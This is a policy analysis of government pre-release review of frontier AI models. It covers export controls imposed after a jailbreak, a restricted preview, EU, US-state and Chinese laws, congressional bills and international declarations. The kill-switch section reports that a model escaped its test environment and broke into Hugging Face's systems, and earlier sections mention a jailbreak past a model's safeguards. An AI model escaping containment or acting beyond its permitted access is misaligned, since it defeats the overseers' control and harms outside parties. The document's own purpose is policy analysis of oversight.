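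Dean Ball, who writes Hyperdimensional, had concluded in June that frontier labs needed a licence in practice. He imagined a country with no drug regulator, where the government invites companies to show it their drugs, insists that this is optional, and then bans a drug indefinitely after a few patients suffer side effects. Companies there would quickly learn to ask for permission first, and Ball thought Anthropic had been naive to rely on the text of the order while it was in several bitter disputes with the administration. He objected to the lack of procedure rather than to the need for approval. A real drug regulator has to give written reasons for rejecting a drug, and the company can appeal, eventually to a court. Anthropic initially got a letter with no specific explanation of the danger.

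In Ball's analogy the company skips the voluntary review, but Anthropic had let the government test Fable 5, and officials had approved it if Reuters's source is right. A reader of Hyperdimensional asked what more the company could have done, and suspected that the administration might have approved the model under the new process and still acted against Anthropic once somebody found a partial jailbreak. If so, early access protects a lab less than Ball's advice assumes. The office that tests a model may not be the one that later restricts it, and the June order gave Commerce, which imposed the controls, only a consulting role.

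The Center for American Progress also describes the system as de facto licensing, but worries more about who holds the power. It argues that without published rules, a president could block one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which he or his family had invested, or secretly demand changes to a model's responses as a condition of release. Anthropic's history made these fears more plausible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls, and Rozenshtein noted that the government reportedly had no plans to apply them to other models with similar hacking capabilities.

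Officials restricted GPT-5.6 even though OpenAI had much better relations with the administration, which is some evidence that Anthropic's treatment was not simply a vendetta. But they used a request and a two-week preview for OpenAI, and a licence requirement with criminal penalties for Anthropic. Part of that difference comes from timing, because a model already on the market is harder to restrict gently. Without published criteria, nobody outside the government can tell how much of the rest came from politics. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat working on an AI bill, complained of "No law. No process. No oversight", as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

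### Whether the risk justified the restrictions

Anthropic had told the government that Mythos-class models were dangerous in the wrong hands, and it relied on Fable 5's safeguards to keep the models' dangerous abilities from the public. When a company that both sides trusted reported a way past the safeguards, officials had reason to worry that the same method might also work for more serious attacks. Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". A shutdown of a few days is also easier to reverse than an attack on a bank. The Center for American Progress conceded that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

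Anthropic's tests suggest that the danger was small. Anthropic found that less capable models, including GPT-5.5, could identify the same flaws. All eight other models it tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same exploit demonstration. If so, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no added capability, and they could still get the same help from other models after Fable 5 was taken offline.

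Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic, which had a lot of money at stake. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk beyond what other public models already posed. He said almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the shutdown had a factual basis. The government has not published a reply. It could have evidence it can't share, such as who was trying to use the method, but its decision to restore the model after one new classifier suggests the problem was fairly narrow.

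A suspension of a few days, while officials and Anthropic checked whether the jailbreak worked for anything worse, would have been easier to defend. After that, the case for keeping the model offline for every user was weak. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, no lab could release anything. UK AISI's findings support this warning, since by late 2025 its testers had found ways past the safeguards of every system they had examined.

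The case for the GPT-5.6 preview is somewhat better. OpenAI reported that the model was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench while producing about a third as much text. In OpenAI's tests on two web browsers, the model found flaws and some building blocks of an exploit but did not complete a full attack without help. Officials were therefore dealing with a strong hacking model whose limits nobody knew precisely. The extra testing also disrupted no existing customers.

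But the choice of 20 customers is harder to justify than the extra time for testing. CAISI could have tested the model just as well while OpenAI gave it to 200 hospitals, banks and software companies of its own choosing. The smaller group reduced the risk of misuse or a leak, but it also left out many defenders. Sacks warned in late June that restricting access to America's best models put the country's strategy for winning the AI race at risk, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He had defended the action against Fable 5 two weeks earlier.

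### From seeing a model to deciding who gets it

OpenAI told officials its plans, showed them what GPT-5.6 could do and answered their questions. None of this gave them legal authority over the launch, but it let them form an opinion while the company could still change its plans. OpenAI had good reason to think that ignoring their opinion would hurt the company. Within about a month, seeing the model had given officials a say over its release.

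With Fable 5, pre-release access did not lead to control in the same way. The government tested the model and allowed the launch, then acted on information from Amazon. Its authority came from export law, which it could have used just as easily without testing the model. Refusing early access would therefore not protect a lab from an order like Lutnick's, and might make one more likely.

To get Fable 5 back online, Anthropic promised officials earlier access to future models and their safeguards, and regular information about misuse. These promises are useful for safety, and Anthropic was already doing some of what they cover. But it made them while its best product was offline and Commerce could decide whether to restore it, so they are voluntary only in a weak sense.

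Officials then tried to make their say over early customers permanent. In CNBC's July report on the Gold Eagle programme, which also appeared as ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a source said that future partner programmes would need explicit government approval for each list of members. Since then, restricted models seem to have faced tighter limits than public ones. In September, Anthropic could offer Mythos 5.1 only to a set of American organisations, although its partners in June had come from more than 15 countries. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reached the general public in September and November with no reported repeat of the June order. The secret framework may be working as Altman hoped, or labs may now be settling disagreements with officials before they become public.

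The main danger for the government is that companies will share less with it. Amazon's report led to the shutdown of a model that Amazon sold through its own cloud service and that was made by a company it had invested in. The next company to find a minor jailbreak might tell only the lab.

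## What laws require before release, and what has been proposed

Labs that share information voluntarily can decide to share less, and the events of June 2026 gave American labs some reason to do so. A law could require them to share information and could also limit what officials do with it. The European Union, California, New York and China all have laws on the release of powerful models. Most of these laws require a document around the time of launch, and only China's makes a company wait for officials before release. Several bills in the US Congress would go further than the California and New York laws, but none had passed by early December.

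### The European Union's early notice and late report

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 52 gives the developer two weeks to notify the European Commission after the model passes that threshold or the developer knows that it will. The cluster of 50,000 chips that would take 58 days to reach President Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ would pass the EU's in under six. If a lab trained a model on that cluster for three months and then tested it for two, the Commission should hear of it more than four months before the launch.

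None of the other laws gives officials such early notice. But the notice only has to show that a model meets the threshold, which reveals little about what the model can do.

The Act also requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. A lab can sign the code of practice to show that it complies. Signatories report on a model's risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, by the time they put the model on the European market. A signatory acting in good faith can take another 15 working days if it supplies an interim report immediately, so customers may have the model for three weeks before officials have the full analysis.

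Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though it still has to obey the Act.

Labs can launch a model without the European Commission's approval, but since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers suit hosted models better than open-weight ones.

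An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, came into force on 27 July, six days before those powers began. It postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them.

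A lab can avoid the European duties for a model by not offering it in Europe. If the review there became slow or intrusive, European customers might get new models late, and officials might learn less about them.

### California and New York, where the main duty is to publish

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and places further duties on large developers, defined as those with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer must publish a report on its website before or when it deploys a new frontier model, and a large developer's report must include summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments.

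A lab can meet this duty by publishing the report at the same moment it releases the model to customers, so state officials and defenders get no advance notice of its contents. The state can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that publishes nothing or makes false statements, which gives labs a reason to avoid repeating the late and missing reports of 2025. The law also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

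The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, drops the ban and follows California's approach. It allows only 72 hours for reporting a safety incident and sets up an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

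The original ban would have been hard to apply because the developer would have judged its own model first, and the state had no testers who could check it before launch. But the ban would have let the state sue over a reckless release. The amended law mostly limits the state to suing over missing or misleading documents.

### China's review before launch

China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closest to requiring a licence. A company that offers the mainland public a service that can influence public opinion must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. In practice, the regulator tests the service, and the company can't open it to the public until the regulator accepts the filing.

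The review mostly covers what the model might say. A 2024 technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values". It calls for companies to build a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers in a sample have to be acceptable. It mentions malware and biological weapons only in a general warning about longer-term dangers.

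The measures exempt models that a company does not offer to the mainland public, including those it uses only internally. Moonshot AI would have to go through the filing process before offering a public chatbot built on Kimi K3 in China, but the process would reveal little about how well the model can break into a foreign bank. The filing system does show that a government can make companies wait for a review without stopping them from competing near the frontier, although a check on political content is probably easier to standardise than one on hacking or biology.

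| Law | What triggers the duty | What the company provides, and to whom | When | Can officials stop the release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ training operations | Notice to the Commission | Within two weeks of passing the threshold or knowing the model will pass it | No approval needed, but the Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
| EU code of practice | The lab's signature | Safety report to the AI Office | By market entry, or up to 15 working days later | Only through the Act |
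| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | Public report | By deployment | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | Similar to California | Public report | By deployment | No |
| China's interim measures | A public service that can influence opinion | Security assessment and filing, to the internet regulator | Before public launch | Yes |

### The bill that one senator stopped

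Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat and vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has made the most direct attempt to give the US government mandatory access. On 29 September 2026, he asked the Senate to pass the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, which would mandate safety reviews, by unanimous consent. A single objection blocks such a request, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Trump and six companies signed their voluntary Joint Commitment the same day. The Senate never held an ordinary vote on the bill, and Cruz's objection is little evidence of how one would have gone.

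Warner had introduced a separate bill in July, the Secure A.I. Development Act, which would make government testing of the most advanced models mandatory (Curi, 2026, *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*). Developers would have to register a frontier model and give the NSA its weights and technical details at least 21 days before putting it on the market (PolicyRisk, 2026, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*). The bill defines frontier models by capability rather than computing power, covering those that perform well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (U.S. Senate, 2026). Unlike the June order, it could therefore cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

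This would give officials much more access than they have now. With the weights, the NSA could run the extra-training tests that CAISI and UK AISI usually cannot. But a second copy of the weights would give thieves another target, and the NSA is an awkward choice of tester because it has an interest in using software flaws. A bill that sent the model to a civilian tester, or let officials work with the weights inside the lab, would avoid part of this problem.

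The minimum fine is also small for a large lab. It is $100,000 for each day the model stays on the market, or $36.5 million a year. A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in that much in less than a day and a half.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had proposed a tougher penalty a year earlier. His bill would have the Energy Department test advanced systems and would set fines of at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs.

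Senators from both parties tried to write a compromise in the autumn. Their draft would have placed a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of September, and that it was unclear whether the senators could even introduce a bill before the election.

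### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would put three levels of duty on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

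| Developer | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report on each new model by deployment; report safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also publish a safety framework, hire an annual auditor and send officials summaries of the risks from internal use |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also hire a licensed private assessor |

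The Commerce Department would license the assessors, which the bill calls independent verification organizations. An assessor would have access to a lab's staff, systems and unredacted records, and would examine internal use as well as public releases. It would report to the lab and Commerce at the same time.

A lab could still release a model between these reports. An assessor has to submit one at least every six months, but Anthropic released three versions of Fable between June and November. Commerce could order an extra assessment at any time if an official heard of a worrying model, but the bill does not require the lab to wait for the result before releasing the model.

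Officials might learn more from a staged release. A lab that gives a model to partners in confidence for security reasons can delay publishing its report until a wider launch, but it must send the report to Commerce by the time the partners get the model. Officials would then have the report throughout the partner stage.

The bill also lets the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", even if a lab is still developing it or using it only internally. There must be a foreseeable risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. An assessor who finds such a risk must alert the secretary within 72 hours.

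The secretary would first issue a provisional order, which could last up to 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to decide within 30 days of the request. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, after which the secretary could renew it. A model could therefore be offline for 135 days before the first renewal. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to 10 years.

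This would be a clear improvement in some ways for a lab in Anthropic's position in June. The secretary would have to describe the danger, explain what would end the order, and share the evidence at a hearing. Anthropic's finding that eight other models could produce the same exploit would also matter, because the definition counts help with weapons only if it is assistance "that is not publicly available".

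A provisional order could last two and a half times as long as the Fable 5 controls, which lasted 18 days. Until the secretary issued a final order, courts could hear only constitutional claims against the provisional one. The secretary could therefore shut down a model for six weeks, let the order lapse, and never have to defend its factual basis in court.

The bill would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would prevent officials from improvising orders that cite such a risk. But Lutnick's letter to Anthropic mentioned foreign military intelligence, so a future secretary might argue that a similar export control served a different purpose.

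### What would happen to the state laws

The FRONTIER Act would also stop states from imposing new substantive duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether California could keep enforcing SB 53. The act sets no end date for these limits on states, whereas an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

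A single set of rules would spare labs from reporting the same incident in several formats, but Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, warned of a gap if Congress cancels state laws before the federal replacement works. Khan, from the think tank Institute for Security and Technology, was analysing a plan OpenAI published in June, but the FRONTIER Act has a similar weakness. Its limits on state law would apply from the start, while large developers would have a year to publish their safety frameworks. Commerce would have 180 days to write the licensing rules for assessors, and the largest labs would have up to a year after the first suitable licence to hire an assessor. The assessments might therefore begin about 18 months after the bill became law, or later if Commerce missed its deadline.

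### Kill switches

The AI Kill Switch Act responds to a different danger, that a lab might lose control of its own model. The Framework (2026), an AI policy newsletter, reported that Lieu and Moran introduced the bipartisan bill in July, days after OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned a separate bill for September. *Senate BLOCKS AI 'kill switch' bill* (Mark, 2026) reported that Kennedy's bill would require developers of advanced AI to install an emergency shut-off, but that the Senate blocked an attempt to speed it up.

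A lab can already switch off a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 within hours. A legal requirement to have a shut-off would be most useful if it made labs practise using it and prove that it works when a model resists or has spread to other computers. But a shut-off is used after something has gone wrong, so requiring one would not by itself let officials see a model any earlier.

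Containment rules would apply sooner than a shut-off. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted to add containment rules to the FRONTIER Act and pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). GPT-5.6 Sol escaped during a test, so better containment might have prevented the break-in, while a shut-off could only have shortened it.

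### Whether the tester should be able to say no

The FRONTIER Act doesn't require anyone to decide, before a model is released to the public, whether to block it, which Third Way's Sexton considers the most important step. He wants a mandatory review of whether each model is safe to release, and a ban on releasing those that fail. He compares this to the rules for cars, medicines and nuclear technology. He also wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get each model first, which would make the staged launch a legal requirement.

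He argues mainly that a lab can withdraw from a voluntary review whenever it likes. He also thinks a fixed procedure would treat labs more equally than the present system, in which the White House already decides case by case what labs may release.

Sexton acknowledges a weakness in the comparison with medicines. Labs release new models every few months, while the US drug regulator can take years to review a drug. Drug trials also have agreed measures of success, which tests of AI models still lack. If the law requires testers to certify that a model is safe, they will have to either claim more than their tests can show or block nearly every model.

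OpenAI's June plan avoids this by requiring a CAISI evaluation of the most capable models without giving CAISI the power to block their release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response. If CAISI missed the deadline, the developer could launch anyway. Khan concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to evaluate their models, so it would be weakest when CAISI was busiest.

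Suppose the law gives CAISI 30 days to test a model, CAISI has two teams that each need all 30 days to test one model, and three labs submit models on the same day. Under OpenAI's plan, the third lab could launch its model untested on day 30. Khan instead suggests a time-limited extension, which would give CAISI until day 60. With a third team, CAISI would finish on time under either rule.

Khan's point also applies to a tester with the power to block a release, which has little basis for using that power if it has not examined the model properly. Congress would therefore get more from paying for testers first, and Khan thinks scarce expert staff and secure facilities would cost more than the computing. But in the worst cases, good testing does not replace the power to block a release. If CAISI finds that a model could help someone start a pandemic, a published warning and a later lawsuit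 are poor substitutes for stopping the launch. Anthropic's June proposal, modeled on aviation regulation, would let the government block or reverse such deployments.

Supporters of licensed private assessors argue that such assessors could hire faster than a government agency and would be harder for a president to pressure. But the lab chooses and pays its assessor, which creates a conflict of interest. The FRONTIER Act tries to limit this conflict by making assessors prove their independence from the industry, and by taking away their licence if a model they verified is later found to be inadequately protected and they had not warned about it. However, the Act also protects assessors from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes, which gives them less reason to be careful.

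Khan counts only about five frontier labs in the United States. Government testers could probably examine that many companies directly, so a private industry of assessors may not be necessary. Private assessors make more sense for continuous checks of security and internal use, which would otherwise put officials inside companies all year.

The best argument for keeping the review voluntary is that nobody yet knows how to write good rules. Khan notes that there is no accepted way to measure loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later officials had still not settled which incidents count. A voluntary scheme can change its tests in a week, and a lab may be more willing to show officials an unfinished model if a bad result carries no penalty.

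This is a good reason not to put particular tests or pass marks into law, but Congress could still require labs to give government testers access to a model for a short fixed period and let the testers choose their methods. Voluntary promises may also become less attractive. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) advised AI companies after the midterm elections to think carefully before making voluntary commitments and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators.

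The law firm expects more congressional oversight after what many called a Democratic "blue tidal wave" in November. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then will have to be reintroduced.

### International declarations

Governments without frontier labs of their own depend on what labs and other governments choose to share. Three initiatives in November 2026 were meant to change this, but none would yet give any government a right to see a model before release.

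Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The companies can decide when testing is appropriate and who does it. The alerts could help a country with no testing institute, but only after an incident has happened. Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign.

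The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the "Manchester Compact" on 30 November, and Britain will pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It could do more than the Paris Call to give governments earlier access, because the G20 includes both the United States and China, and "independent checks" could come to mean tests by public institutes before release. UK AISI still relies on the labs' consent for access, and in September the White House briefly persuaded the labs to make it wait. If the United States signed a compact that protected access for allied testers, the White House would find it harder to do that again. But Burnham has so far proposed only the compact's subjects, and he wants international principles before a British AI law, so UK AISI may have to rely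 on the labs' goodwill for some time.

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, called on 23 November for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. Of the proposals, this framework would cover the most countries, including those that no lab has a commercial reason to consult. It is also the furthest from giving governments access to models, because the UN cannot compel a company in California or Beijing to hand one over. Any inspectors would need the consent of the American and Chinese governments.
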